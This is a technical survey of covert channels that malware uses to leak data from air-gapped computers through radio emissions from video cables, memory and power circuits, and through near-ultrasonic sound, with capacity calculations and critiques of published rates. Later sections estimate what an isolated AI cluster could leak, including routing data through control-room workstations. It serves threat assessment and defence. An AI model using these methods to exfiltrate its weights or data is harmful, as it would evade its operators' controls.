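# Covert physical channels out of air-gapped computers and their bandwidth limits

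## Air gaps, covert channels and what limits their speed

An air-gapped computer or network has no wired or wireless connection to any outside network. Governments, armed forces, banks and operators of critical infrastructure use air gaps to protect their most sensitive data from attackers on the internet. Data still has to move in and out, and *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) describes how staff usually carry files across on removable media such as USB drives.

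A computer behind an air gap still gives off radio waves, sound, light and heat while it runs, and the current it draws varies with its workload. Malware on the machine can vary one of these on purpose to encode data, and a receiver close enough to pick up the pattern can decode it. Researchers have studied such links for more than 25 years (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025, *Talking to the Airgap*). Most are slow compared with an ordinary network, which limits what an attacker could steal through them. An encryption key is a few hundred or a few thousand bits long. The model weights of a leading AI system (its learned numbers, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model) are more than a billion times larger.

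### Lampson's confinement problem

The term "covert channel" comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), a paper about programs that share one computer. Lampson imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on confidential data. The customer can notice if the service gives wrong answers, but will usually see no sign that it has passed the data to the program's owner. Lampson named the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

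Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as the service writing the data into a file that its owner reads later. The service can also encode a message in the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. Lampson thought a strict format for bills would cut that message to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would be much harder. If the operating system prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, the service can open and close a file in a pattern. The owner recovers the pattern by trying to write to the file and noting when the attempt fails. The last leak on the list needs no file. The service alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a program running alongside it measures how the machine speeds up and slows down.

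Lampson reserved the term "covert channels" for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on the machine's load. He granted that load is a noisy signal, but pointed out that information theory supplies encodings that get a message through noise reliably as long as the effect is not zero. A smaller effect only lowers the data rate. The same reasoning applies to a computer that leaks through a faint radio signal or a slight change in temperature.

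His remedy was to have the operating system control all of a confined program's effects on the load, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Because this could be very inefficient, he suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead for customers who could accept some leakage. Later security standards adopted this alternative and set thresholds in bits per second.

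The meaning of the term has shifted since. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recalls that Lampson's usage left out leaks through stored data, such as the trick with the locked file, which specialists later counted as covert channels too. The official US definition, in the *covert channel* glossary entry of NIST, the US standards agency, covers only an "intra-system" channel between two cooperating entities. That fits two programs on one machine better than a computer and a phone in the corridor. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses, more broadly includes any path that can transfer information in a way the system's designers did not intend. Research on air gaps needs the broader sense, and Carrara (2016), in *Air-Gap Covert Channels*, explicitly extended the term to systems that are physically and electronically isolated from one another. In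 this literature, a covert channel is a path that was not meant for communication but that a sender inside the system deliberately uses to carry information.

### Side channels, covert channels and implants

The words "on purpose" and "inside the system" separate covert channels from two neighbours that people often lump in with them.

A side channel is a leak that an outsider reads passively, with no cooperating sender. For example, someone in the next room with an antenna can pick up the radio waves from a video cable and rebuild the picture on the screen. The computer emits this signal, which engineers call a compromising emanation, as a by-product of its ordinary work. The eavesdropper gets only what the screen happens to show, and a search of the computer for malware would find nothing.

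Malware can leak data from an air-gapped computer by blinking a light. *LED-it-GO* (2017), the standard example, describes malware that sends data through the hard-drive activity light by timing its reads and writes to the disk. Here the attacker chooses what to send. Because the hardware is unmodified, this is a software-only channel, and the malware can use only the lights, speakers or cables the machine already has.

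The remaining case is a transmitter hidden in a plug. *ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) mentions COTTONMOTH, a USB connector with a built-in radio transceiver, which appears in the documents that Edward Snowden leaked. Such a device is an implant, meaning hardware that someone has secretly added or altered. An implant's designers choose its antenna and frequency, so its speed has little bearing on what malware alone could do with an ordinary USB port. Carrara also excludes modified hardware from his main object of study, the "out-of-band" covert channel, which he defines as one between physically unmodified systems.

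### What the research assumes

Nearly all research on air-gap covert channels assumes that malware is already running on the isolated machine and that a receiver is within range. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026), which describes a channel that signals by switching the power or state of USB devices, assumes malware with administrator rights and puts the initial break-in outside its scope. Staat and colleagues also start from code that the attacker already controls, and describe this as the assumption of the literature on getting data out. *ODINI*, which sends data by magnetic field, describes an attack in four steps (infect the system, plant a receiver, gather the data, send it), but its measurements concern the sending.

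The access the malware needs varies. *SPECTER* needs administrator rights, but Guri and colleagues ran their magnetic sender as an ordinary user's program, and also from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that normally keeps a program away from the real hardware.

It is fairly reasonable to assume that an attacker can infect an air-gapped computer. Guri cites a count by the security company ESET of more than 17 malware frameworks designed for air-gapped networks. Two famous examples, Agent.btz on a classified US military network and Stuxnet, reportedly arrived on USB drives. But these drives can also carry data out. USBCulprit, discovered in 2020, looks for documents on an infected machine and hides encrypted copies on a USB drive. Carrara recounts that Fanny kept a hidden storage area on infected drives and used it to deliver commands and bring back the results. An attacker whose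 drive travels in both directions can get data out far faster than by flickering a light. Covert physical channels matter most where drives only travel inwards, or where guards check what leaves.

The receiver is harder to arrange. The magnetic channel in *ODINI* needs a sensor hidden about a metre from the computer, with its own link to pass the data on. In the radio version of their experiment, Choi and colleagues laid the antenna directly against the USB cable. A phone in an employee's pocket or a camera with a view through a window is easier to arrange, but most of these channels need a receiver close by.

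Staat and colleagues point out that sending data into an air-gapped computer has been studied much less than getting data out. Their own experiment turned an ordinary circuit board with no radio into a radio receiver, so that an attacker could send it commands, but it too needed the attacker's code on the board beforehand. Most outbound channels run one way only, so the malware cannot know whether anybody received any of the data.

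### Signal, noise and the ceiling on speed

Every receiver picks up the signal together with noise from other electronics, the surroundings and its own circuits. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. These ratios span many orders of magnitude, so engineers usually write them in decibels (dB), calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. At −20 dB the signal has one hundredth of the noise's power, at 0 dB the two are equal, at 10 dB the signal has ten times the noise's power, and at 20 dB it has a hundred times.

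Attenuation, the loss of signal power over distance or through a barrier, is also measured in decibels, so it can be subtracted from the signal-to-noise ratio when the noise is the same on both sides. A wall with 30 dB of attenuation lets through a thousandth of the power, so a signal 20 dB above the noise on the near side is then 10 dB below it on the far side.

(One trap: the ratio is of powers, and instruments often measure something else. In one *ODINI* test the sensor registered a field of 0.014 millitesla against noise of about 0.008, a ratio of only 1.75. Power goes with the square of the field, so the power ratio is about 3, which Guri and colleagues give as 4.8 dB.)

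The highest data rate at which a channel can carry information with arbitrarily few errors is its channel capacity, and the Shannon–Hartley formula gives it:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the frequency bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range the signal occupies. S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain number, so values in decibels have to be converted first.

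The formula follows from a rough argument. In a band B hertz wide, a signal can take about 2B independent values per second. Noise blurs nearby values together, so a receiver can tell apart only about √(1 + S/N) levels. Each value therefore carries log₂ √(1 + S/N) bits, which is half of log₂(1 + S/N), and multiplying by 2B gives the formula. Shannon's proof is much more rigorous and assumes random noise spread evenly over the band.

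A 20 MHz band is about as wide as one ordinary Wi-Fi channel. If the signal is 20 dB above the noise, S/N is 100, log₂(101) is about 6.66, and the capacity is about 133 Mbit/s. If the signal is 20 dB below the noise, S/N is 0.01, log₂(1.01) is about 0.0144, and the capacity is still about 290 kbit/s. For comparison, the table also includes a 50 Hz band, the width that Guri and colleagues assumed for their magnetic channel.

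| Signal-to-noise ratio | S/N as a plain number | Capacity of a 20 MHz band | Capacity of a 50 Hz band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100 | 133 Mbit/s | 333 bit/s |
| 10 dB | 10 | 69 Mbit/s | 173 bit/s |
| 0 dB | 1 | 20 Mbit/s | 50 bit/s |
| −10 dB | 0.1 | 2.8 Mbit/s | 6.9 bit/s |
| −20 dB | 0.01 | 290 kbit/s | 0.72 bit/s |

A signal weaker than the noise can still carry data if the sender spends longer on each bit. If the sender repeats a value a hundred times and the receiver averages the copies, the random noise largely cancels while the signal remains. A signal that started 20 dB below the noise then comes out level with it, which is a numerical example of Lampson's remark about small effects.

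The table also shows that the effect of a 10 dB loss depends on the starting signal-to-noise ratio. Capacity falls by slightly less than half when the ratio drops from 20 dB to 10 dB, but about tenfold when it drops from −10 dB to −20 dB. Shielding therefore reduces the data rate less than its decibel figure suggests while the signal stays well above the noise, and becomes much more effective once the signal is below the noise.

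The capacities of the two bands differ by a factor of 400,000 in every row. A stronger signal cannot make up the difference, because capacity grows with the logarithm of S/N but in direct proportion to B. To get 1 Mbit/s through a 50 Hz band, the signal would have to be some 60,000 dB above the noise, which is physically absurd. A slow physical process can therefore carry only a low bit rate, whatever the attacker does. Heat is the extreme case, because the sender has to wait for the machine to warm up and cool down again, as *Oops!...I think I scanned a malware* (2017) notes. Choi and colleagues' comparison table gives a rate of 1 to 8 bits per hour for heat from a processor. Low-frequency magnetic channels are faster but still have a hard limit. Guri and colleagues, whose sensor took at most 154 samples per second, calculated that a 50 Hz band has a capacity of 300 bit/s close to a desktop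 computer, falling to 30 bit/s further away.

Video cables and memory chips switch many millions of times per second, so their radio emissions can provide a band tens of megahertz wide. Some radio channels are still slow. The same comparison table gives 160 to 640 bit/s for malware that turns a USB port's data lines into a transmitter. Figures like that reflect a weak signal, a crude improvised transmitter and one research team's equipment, and they are far below the limit set by the band, whereas heat channels between two computers already run close to their limit.

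### Reading a published data rate

Units for channel speed and file size are easy to confuse. A bit is a single one or zero, and a byte is eight bits. Papers on covert channels mostly give speeds in bits per second (bit/s, or bps), while file sizes are in bytes (B). A one-megabyte file holds 8 million bits, so sending it at 1,000 bit/s takes about two hours and thirteen minutes. Someone who forgot the factor of eight would get about 17 minutes. Some papers use bits per hour instead. *LED-it-GO* lists a fan-noise channel at 900 bits per hour and a hard-disk-noise channel at 10,000 bits per hour. *xLED* (2017), a paper on router status lights, lists the same two channels at 0.25 and 3 bit/s, which are the same rates after rounding. Older standards also call the data rate "bandwidth", although, as Millen observes, bandwidth is a property of analog communication that engineers measure in hertz.

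Papers tend to report a channel's best rate and best distance, which often come from different experiments. A table in *ODINI* lists 40 bit/s beside a distance of 100 to 150 cm, but in the measurements 40 bit/s worked only at very short range. At that rate, a desktop computer's signal came through without errors at 5 cm, but a fifth of the bits were wrong at 20 cm. At a metre the working rate was 1 bit/s, a fortieth of the rate in the table. For their inbound radio channel, Staat and colleagues give "tens of meters" and up to 100 kbit/s in the same sentence of the abstract, but the introduction gives 1 kbit/s over 20 m, which is the pair to use.

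A raw rate counts every bit the sender transmits, including those that arrive wrong. If a channel flips each bit at random with probability p, error correction can deliver at most 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) correct bits for each bit sent. That limit is 0.53 when p is 10% and 0.19 when p is 25%. The same desktop computer, measured at 40 cm, sent 1 bit/s with no errors and 10 bit/s with 25% errors. Ideal correction would reduce the second rate to 1.9 bit/s.

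For simplicity, Guri and colleagues did not correct errors. Each packet carried 32 bits of data and one parity bit, which can reveal an error but not repair it. At a metre, with 10% of that computer's bits wrong, only about one packet in thirty would arrive intact (if the errors are independent), and since the malware gets no reply, it cannot tell which packets to send again. *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* (2026) describes experiments in which a smart bulb signalled by dimming and sent every bit three times so that the receiver could repair errors. Between about 1% and 5% of the transmitted bits came out wrong. A majority vote over three copies reduces a 5% error rate to roughly 0.7%, but it also cuts the useful data rate to a third of the raw rate.

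Published figures also depend on the receiver. Choi and colleagues tried three on the same USB channel. A phone plugged in to charge received 0.2 to 0.25 bit/s through changes in its charging state, and watching a USB mouse go on and off gave 1.0 bit/s. The third receiver was a software-defined radio (a radio that does most of its decoding in software), but the comparison table gives no separate rate for it. A wealthier attacker could do better than the laboratory did. Guri and colleagues say that more sensitive magnetometers would pick up their signal from further away. But a laboratory team knows exactly where the sender is and when it starts, and can put the sensor wherever it works best, so laboratory figures can overstate as well as understate what an attacker would achieve.

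Finally, a channel carries less data over a day than its peak rate implies. The *SPECTER* software waits one second after each bit on Windows, and each command takes a little more time, so a long transmission would run somewhat below the reported 1.0 bit/s. The larger loss comes from having to stay hidden. Carrara's sound channels reached hundreds of bits per second when people in the room were not supposed to notice, and thousands when nobody was there. A mouse that keeps switching off will annoy its user, and Choi and colleagues accept that the attacker has to wait until nobody is around when such effects are noticeable. If that means eight hours a night at 1 bit/s, the channel carries 28,800 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes, per day.

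## Radio signals from cables, memory and other electronics

A steady current in a wire produces a steady magnetic field that does not radiate. When the current changes, the changing magnetic field produces an electric field, a changing electric field produces a magnetic one, and part of the energy leaves the wire as a radio wave. Digital circuits switch currents on and off abruptly, millions or billions of times a second, so every computer emits radio waves, even one with no radio in it.

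The rate of switching sets the frequency. A current that pulses once every microsecond radiates at 1 MHz and, because the pulses have sharp edges, also at multiples of 1 MHz, called harmonics. An attacker can use a harmonic if the basic frequency is inconvenient, but the signal is usually weaker.

Frequency also affects range. A wire radiates well only if its length is a fair fraction of the wavelength. Pixels pass through an ordinary full-HD video cable at 148.5 MHz, a wavelength of about two metres, so a cable one or two metres long makes a decent antenna. The circuits that feed power to a processor switch at around 1 MHz or less, where the wavelength is 300 m or more, far longer than anything in a laptop. Very little of their energy leaves as a wave, so a receiver in the same room mostly picks up the field that surrounds the circuit. In theory, the strength of that field falls with the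 cube of the distance, whereas the strength of a radio wave falls only in proportion to distance. Doubling the distance weakens a radio wave by 6 dB and the surrounding field by about 18 dB.

Software controls what data a cable carries and when the processor reads from memory or sits idle, and each of these choices changes the strength or frequency of the signal the hardware emits. *TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), a paper on video cables, compares the effect to a "fully digital" radio, which builds its signal by switching a binary output very fast, without most of the usual analog parts. In principle, any interface that outputs fast binary signals can act as this kind of transmitter.

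The speed of such a channel depends heavily on how finely software can time the hardware. A full-HD video cable carries a new pixel about every 7 nanoseconds. A burst of memory accesses takes a few hundred nanoseconds. A program that tries to put the processor to sleep for less than about 10 microseconds gets unpredictable results. The fastest published rates fall in the same order, from megabits per second for video cables to hundreds of kilobits for memory and a few kilobits for processors.

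### Video cables

A monitor's picture travels down the cable pixel by pixel and line by line, usually 60 times a second and always in the same order. Whoever controls the picture therefore controls the voltage on the cable from moment to moment. An early demonstration, *TEMPEST for Eliza*, used patterns on a screen to play music on an AM radio less than 5 m away (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *TEMPEST-LoRa*).

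AirHopper, which Guri's group published in 2014, used the same effect to send data. It displayed images that made the cable transmit in the FM broadcast band, where a phone with an FM radio could receive the signal. Sun and colleagues list it at 100 to 480 bit/s over 7 to 22 m, and Zhang and colleagues list 480 bit/s and 7 m.

Attacks of this kind usually need somebody to bring a suitable radio close to the target, but TEMPEST-LoRa uses receivers that may already be there. LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio standard for sensors, trackers and similar devices, and many of its gateways forward the packets they receive to the internet. The malware uses harmonics of the video signal to produce valid LoRa packets, which an ordinary gateway accepts. LoRa also works well with weak signals because it encodes data in chirps, which are tones that sweep across a range of frequencies. The shape of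 the sweep is known in advance, so the receiver can add up the energy of the entire chirp before decoding it.

*TrojPix* lists 21.6 kbit/s and 87.5 m in one row of its comparison table, but the two figures come from different settings. At the fastest setting, with an HDMI cable, a commercial LoRa receiver picked up 21.6 kbit/s at 10 m and 21.0 kbit/s at 40 m, the far end of the office where the tests took place. With a VGA cable, the fastest setting delivered 20.5 kbit/s at 20 m, and the results for 30 m are blank. The 87.5 m came from an outdoor test at a setting that carries 1.16 kbit/s. With a cheap software-defined radio and their own signal format, Sun and colleagues reached 112 m over HDMI and 132 m over VGA, at 180 bit/s.

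The 87.5 m maximum is the farthest point at which Sun and colleagues could still find correctly decoded packets, and those packets carried only 24 bits each. A packet also has to fit into one frame, because the cable carries no picture for a moment between frames. At the fastest setting, every packet of up to 360 bits arrived, but 400-bit packets were too long and none arrived.

Concrete weakened the signal considerably but did not block it. With the receiver 15 m away behind a 30 cm exterior wall, the received power was −108 to −112 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt). At 10 m, behind two 25 cm interior walls, it was −115 to −120 dBm. The weakest signals in the distance tests were between −120 and −124 dBm, so two walls left almost no margin.

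Anyone looking at the screen would notice the patterns that TEMPEST-LoRa displays, so the malware waits until the computer is unattended and turns the screen black while the cable stays active.

#### TrojPix

TrojPix hides its data in an ordinary picture. A fixed rule converts each 8-bit colour value into a 10-bit symbol for the HDMI cable, and two nearly identical colours can produce symbols that switch between 0 and 1 in quite different patterns. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues changed only the lowest bit of the blue value in one rectangle of the screen. The change is barely visible, but a probe near the cable picked up a difference. The malware makes similarly slight changes to the brightness of small groups of pixels, and the receiver reads the resulting changes in signal strength as ones and zeros. Fifty volunteers compared the screen before and after the changes, and none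 noticed a difference.

The malware can also show a black screen so that the monitor appears to be in standby. Either way, it stops sending as soon as somebody touches the mouse or keyboard, so it works while the user is reading or away from the desk. The monitor must be connected and switched on.

The receiver was a laboratory-grade software-defined radio with a directional antenna and a low-noise amplifier. It took far too few samples to see individual pixels. At 20 million samples per second, each sample averages over about seven of them. The peak data rate rose almost in step with the sampling rate:

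| Samples per second | Peak data rate with the antenna 20 m away |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 1.8 Mbit/s |
| 10 million | 3.8 Mbit/s |
| 15 million | 5.9 Mbit/s |
| 20 million | 8.1 Mbit/s |

So the team's radio limited the rate to 8.1 Mbit/s, and Zhang and colleagues expect faster equipment to raise it. At 20 m the signal was about 15 dB above the noise, and the Shannon–Hartley formula gives a 20 MHz band at that ratio a capacity of roughly 100 Mbit/s. A sender that has to keep its changes invisible could not use all of this capacity, but the measured rate is less than a tenth of it.

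File transfers were slower than the peak rate. With the antenna 10 m away, a 10 MB file arrived in 41.6 seconds, or about 2 Mbit/s, with no wrong characters. Part of the gap comes from the sampling rate, since the team's standard setting was 10 million samples per second, and part must come from the extra bits for synchronisation and error correction. For planning, 2 Mbit/s is the better figure because it was measured on complete files that arrived intact.

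Accuracy before error correction fell with distance. The last column below gives the share of the raw rate that ideal error correction could deliver, calculated with the formula for a channel that flips bits at random.

| Position of the antenna | Raw bits correct | Raw bits wrong | Best possible share of the raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, no wall | 99.96% | 0.04% | 99% |
| 10 m, behind 30 cm of concrete | 99.14% | 0.86% | 93% |
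| 20 m, no wall | 99.19% | 0.81% | 93% |
| 120 m, no wall | 91.02% | 8.98% | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that walls have only a limited impact, which is fair in terms of useful data. The wall multiplied the errors by about twenty, but they were so rare to begin with that error correction still recovers nearly all the data. At 120 m, almost one bit in eleven was wrong. With ideal error correction, a sender that kept the same raw speed could still deliver useful data at more than half that speed, but errors on this channel come in bursts and practical codes fall short of the ideal.

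The 208 m result in the abstract rests on much less evidence. The team moved the receiver away outdoors until it recovered one complete packet at 208 m, with a correct checksum, and reported no data rate for that distance. One packet proves that the signal gets that far but gives very little indication of how much data an attacker could collect there in an hour.

Other conditions had little effect on accuracy. Fifteen cables from eight brands, 0.5 to 5 m long and each with its own shielding, all gave between 98.8% and 99.4% correct bits at 20 m. Accuracy was also about the same across twelve monitors and in eight directions around the desk. Three other monitors running within half a metre of the target reduced it from 99.19% to 98.81%. All of these tests used resolutions up to full HD, and the team left the extension to all mainstream video interfaces for future work. The results may not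 apply to DisplayPort, the other common monitor connection, because it scrambles data before sending it, so a given pixel no longer produces a given signal.

### Memory

A clock signal, typically at hundreds of megahertz, times a computer's main memory and leaks out as a radio signal whenever the machine is on. Reading and writing memory changes the strength of the leak. GSMem, published by Guri's group in 2015, used this for on–off signalling, with intense memory use for a one and none for a zero. The signal fell in a band near that of mobile phones, and a phone with altered firmware could receive it. Sun and colleagues list speeds of 100 to 1,000 bit/s at distances of 1 to 5.5 m. Zhang and colleagues give the same top speed but a distance of 1.5 m.

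*GSMem* reported an error rate of 0.087% at 1,000 bit/s. Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos rebuilt the channel for comparison in *BitJabber* and measured 4.7% at the same speed. They attributed the difference to their cheaper receiver and a noisier, more realistic office. Behind a 15 cm concrete wall, their rebuilt channel had an error rate at that speed of 38% from one desktop computer and 5.5% from another, which radiated more strongly and had less interference near its clock frequency.

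BitJabber got its speed by removing a deliberate variation in the memory clock's frequency. Regulators limit how much radio power a product may emit at any one frequency, so most computers vary the clock slightly around its nominal frequency to spread the emission over a wider range. An eavesdropper then sees a broad, faint hump instead of a sharp peak. But the variation repeats, so Zhan and colleagues could work out its shape from the received signal and subtract it. This gathers the clock's energy back into a narrow line and spreads out unrelated noise, which does not share the variation. Both effects raise the signal-to-noise ratio.

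With the peak restored, steady memory activity produces smaller peaks on either side of it, and their spacing depends on the access rate. The malware uses a different access rate for each symbol. Two rates encode one bit per symbol and eight encode three, so eight rates at 100,000 symbols per second give 300 kbit/s.

Zhan and colleagues measured the 300 kbit/s rate with the antenna close to the computer, at the spot where the signal was strongest, and 0.94% of the bits were wrong. The same desktop sent 100 kbit/s, using two speeds of access, with an error rate of 0.26%. They also placed the computer half a metre from a 15 cm concrete wall and the antenna in the next office. The computer still sent 100 kbit/s, but the error rate roughly doubled to 0.5%. They did not report 300 kbit/s through the wall.

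The team gives two reasons for stopping at 300 kbit/s. Above 100,000 symbols per second, the timing of the memory accesses becomes unstable. Eight speeds already spread the signal over nearly all of the 25 MHz that the team observed, so more speeds would begin to overlap. Different hardware could change these limits.

With the computers in their metal cases, the signal was usable only up to about 3 m away. When a tempered-glass panel replaced the metal side plate, the team could easily receive strong signals from more than 8 m. Both test machines were Dell desktops with DDR3 memory, which is now two generations old. The second machine gave fewer errors than the first in the same tests, so differences between ordinary office computers can noticeably affect the error rate.

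Later work on memory has aimed for flexibility or range, and has been slower. NoiseSDR shapes the memory's emissions into many standard types of radio signal, and Sun and colleagues list it at up to 2.56 kbit/s within 5 m. RAMBO, a 2024 channel from Guri, sent 1,000 bit/s up to 3 m with 2 to 4% of the bits wrong, and 100 bit/s up to 7 m with almost none wrong. EMLoRa used LoRa's chirps for memory emissions and reached 40 to 137 m, but at only 1.25 to 14 bit/s. Air-Fi moved the emissions into the Wi-Fi band, where a Wi-Fi adapter with modified firmware can receive them at 1 to 16 bit/s.

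Yu, Fu and colleagues object that most demonstrations with memory assume an ideal radio environment and a stationary sender and receiver, which makes them less convincing as attacks on real sites. The BitJabber experiments partly address the objection about noise, because they ran in a working office building with phone masts and other electronics around. However, the antenna was kept still, and in the close-range tests it was in the best possible position.

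### USB, SATA and Ethernet cables

Other cables that carry fast digital signals can radiate too. USBee, another channel from Guri's group, is a USB transmitter with a top speed of 640 bit/s. Its receiver is a software-defined radio, and neither Zhan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues give a distance for it. SATAn uses the cable that connects a disk drive to the motherboard, and Zhang and colleagues describe its signal as receivable at short distances. What appears to be its row in their table shows 250 bit/s and 2.25 m, but lists the emitter as general-purpose pins instead of a SATA cable, so the numbers may belong to another channel. LANTENNA, also from Guri, uses Ethernet cables in a similar way.

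Malware has much less control over the signals in these cables than over those in a video cable. A program can choose every pixel on the screen, and the video cable sends the pixels in a fixed order at a fixed speed. But when a program writes to a disk or a network, the operating system and the device controller determine when the data moves and what else is sent with it.

### Voltage regulators and power supplies

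A processor runs at about one volt, while a laptop's battery or adapter supplies 10 to 20 volts. The voltage regulator lowers the voltage by recharging a capacitor in short, strong bursts of current, typically once every one to four microseconds. The bursts therefore radiate at a frequency between 250 kHz and 1 MHz and at its harmonics. A busy processor drains the capacitor quickly, which makes the bursts large. When the processor is idle, the regulator saves energy by skipping some bursts, and the emission becomes much weaker. Malware can therefore signal by alternately making the processor work and leaving it idle.

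In *A New Side-Channel Vulnerability on Modern Computers by Exploiting Electromagnetic Emanations* (2020), Sehatbakhsh, Yilmaz and colleagues confirmed this explanation by switching off the processor's power-saving features. With either of the two main kinds disabled, the signal still varied with the program's activity. With both disabled, the emission stayed strong whatever the program did.

The tests covered six laptops from four makers. With a $25 software-defined radio and a coin-sized coil 10 cm away, the fastest laptop, a 2015 MacBook Pro, sent 3.7 kbit/s. The paper's text gives an error rate below 0.1%, but its results table shows 3% for that laptop, and the table is the safer source. A Lenovo running Linux reached 3.0 kbit/s with 0.5% of the bits wrong. The two Windows laptops stayed just under 1 kbit/s because Windows controls short pauses less precisely than Linux or macOS. The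 operating system's timer limited the speed more than the radio signal did.

The longer-distance tests used a $200 loop antenna that fits into a briefcase. One Dell laptop sent 1.9 kbit/s over 1 m and 1.1 kbit/s over 2.5 m, each with just under 1% of the bits wrong. Through a 35 cm wall, at a total distance of 1.5 m, the rate was 821 bit/s with 0.6% errors. When other programs loaded the processor heavily, the Linux and macOS laptops had to transmit 15% more slowly on average to keep the error rate the same. Long periods of heavy load could force the sender to pause.

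*COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022) also varies the load on the processor, but it uses much lower frequencies. It makes several processor cores start and stop work together in a steady rhythm, so that the computer's power circuits radiate at frequencies below about 60 kHz. Low frequencies allow a simpler receiver. Sound inputs on phones and laptops can digitise signals up to about 24 kHz, so a one-dollar loop antenna plugged into the headphone socket is enough. Guri notes that an attacker could disguise the antenna as earphones.

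Three desktop computers sent 1,000 bit/s with 0.8% to 1.8% of the bits wrong, and 200 bit/s with no errors. A laptop sent 100 bit/s and a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, sent 200 bit/s, both without errors. Guri does not say how far away the receiver was in these tests. The 2 m in the paper's title comes from separate measurements of signal strength, which varied widely. One desktop's signal was 28.6 dB above the noise right beside the machine but only 2.5 dB above it at 60 cm, while another's was still 12 dB above the noise at 2 m. The paper therefore does not show that 1,000 bit/s is achievable at 2 m.

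In the table below, each result's speed and distance come from the same test, or as close to that as the paper allows.

| Emitter | Source | Data rate | Position of the receiver | Bits wrong | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video cable | Zhang and colleagues | 8.1 Mbit/s (peak) | 20 m | about 0.8% | Laboratory software-defined radio, directional antenna |
| Video cable | Zhang and colleagues | about 2 Mbit/s (files) | 10 m | None after correction | The same |
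| Video cable | Sun and colleagues | 21.6 kbit/s | 10 m | No packets lost | Commercial LoRa receiver |
| Video cable | Sun and colleagues | 1.16 kbit/s | 87.5 m, outdoors | Some packets correct | Commercial LoRa gateway |
| Memory | Zhan and colleagues | 300 kbit/s | Close to the computer | 0.94% | Low-cost software-defined radio |
| Memory | Zhan and colleagues | 100 kbit/s | Next room, 15 cm concrete | 0.5% | The same |
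| Voltage regulator | Sehatbakhsh and colleagues | 3.7 kbit/s | 10 cm | 3% | $25 radio and small coil |
| Voltage regulator | Sehatbakhsh and colleagues | 1.1 kbit/s | 2.5 m | 0.8% | $25 radio and loop antenna |
| Power circuits | Guri | 1 kbit/s | Not stated | 0.8–1.8% | Phone or laptop with a $1 antenna |

### Which of these emitters an AI server has

The experiments in the table used desktops, laptops, monitors, a Raspberry Pi and, in Sun and colleagues' work, two projectors and a television. None used a server, an AI accelerator or a rack, so we can only estimate what AI hardware could leak by radio by considering its parts.

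**Memory** is the closest match, because AI servers contain a lot of it and their processors use the same general kind of clocked memory as a desktop. BitJabber worked through a desktop case at 3 m at most. A server's metal chassis and rack could cut that distance considerably, though perhaps not by much if the chassis has large openings for air. An accelerator's own memory should be a poor antenna at the frequencies these attacks use, because it sits in the same package as the chip, with connections only millimetres long. BitJabber's sender also relied on instructions for ordinary processors and would need a new design to run on an accelerator.

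Neighbouring machines may also interfere with the signal. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a defender could jam BitJabber with noise that varies in frequency the same way the memory clock does, which would disrupt the step that gathers the signal together. A hall full of servers with the same nominal clock frequency might produce similar noise by accident. An attacker with malware on many servers could in principle have each one send a different part of the data, and ten BitJabber senders that did not disturb one another would reach 3 Mbit/s. Whether a receiver could separate their signals is an open question.

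**Power circuits** are plentiful in a rack, and AI accelerators draw several times the power of the processors in these experiments. Their larger currents should produce stronger emissions. In COVID-bit, the signal from one desktop rose from 2 dB with two cores working to 20 dB with 24, and running the sender inside a virtual machine, as cloud customers do, weakened it by only 2 to 8 dB. A stronger signal would mostly increase the range, because speed depends on how quickly software can switch the load up and down, and large power systems do not respond faster than small ones. The malware would also need to control the load. Interrupting an accelerator's training or inference in a pattern would slow the job and might show up in the operator's usage statistics. Using only a server's ordinary processor would be less conspicuous. A reasonable guess for this channel is roughly the kilobits per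 second of the laptop tests, at a distance of a few metres.

**Copper links** are numerous in a rack of AI servers and run far faster than HDMI, but they are harder for an attacker to use than a video cable. Modern high-speed links generally scramble their data, partly to avoid regular patterns that would radiate strongly, whereas TrojPix depends on knowing which signal a given pixel will produce. Zhang and colleagues propose randomising the transmission order as a defence, arguing that an attacker who cannot predict the sequence can recover little from the emissions. Scrambling has a similar effect, although some scramblers follow a published rule that malware might be able to anticipate. If it could not, a sender could still switch a link between speeds or change how busy it is, which would be a far cruder signal.

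Administrators manage servers over the network, and most machines in a data centre run with no monitor attached. TrojPix and TEMPEST-LoRa both assume a monitor and a cable that carries a picture, so the megabit rates do not apply to a typical server rack.

Video-cable attacks can still work against an isolated AI cluster, because its staff need workstations with monitors to log in, watch jobs and read results. If malware can copy data from the servers to one of these workstations over the internal network, it can then transmit the data by radio from the video cable. The antenna can be 10 m away behind a concrete wall, or 20 m away with no wall in between. The fastest radio channel in such a facility probably starts in the control room, and it can carry only what the internal network allows the workstation there to read.

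## Sound and ultrasound from speakers, fans and drives

Most of the fast radio channels need special receiving equipment. A sound channel needs only a microphone, which phones, laptops and smartwatches all have. The drawback is that people can hear sound too. Human hearing ends at about 20 kHz, and most adults hear very little above 18 kHz. Ordinary sound hardware can handle tones up to about 24 kHz, so a computer can use its own speakers to play sounds that hardly anyone in the room will notice. The range from 18 to 24 kHz is usually called near-ultrasonic.

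### A network of laptops

Hanspach and Goetz (2014), in *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air*, linked five Lenovo laptops by sound, using only the built-in speakers and microphones. They adapted a system that a German military research department had developed for underwater communication, which usually relies on sound because sea water absorbs radio waves. The sender hops between many frequencies, so a late echo does little harm because the receiver has already moved to another frequency.

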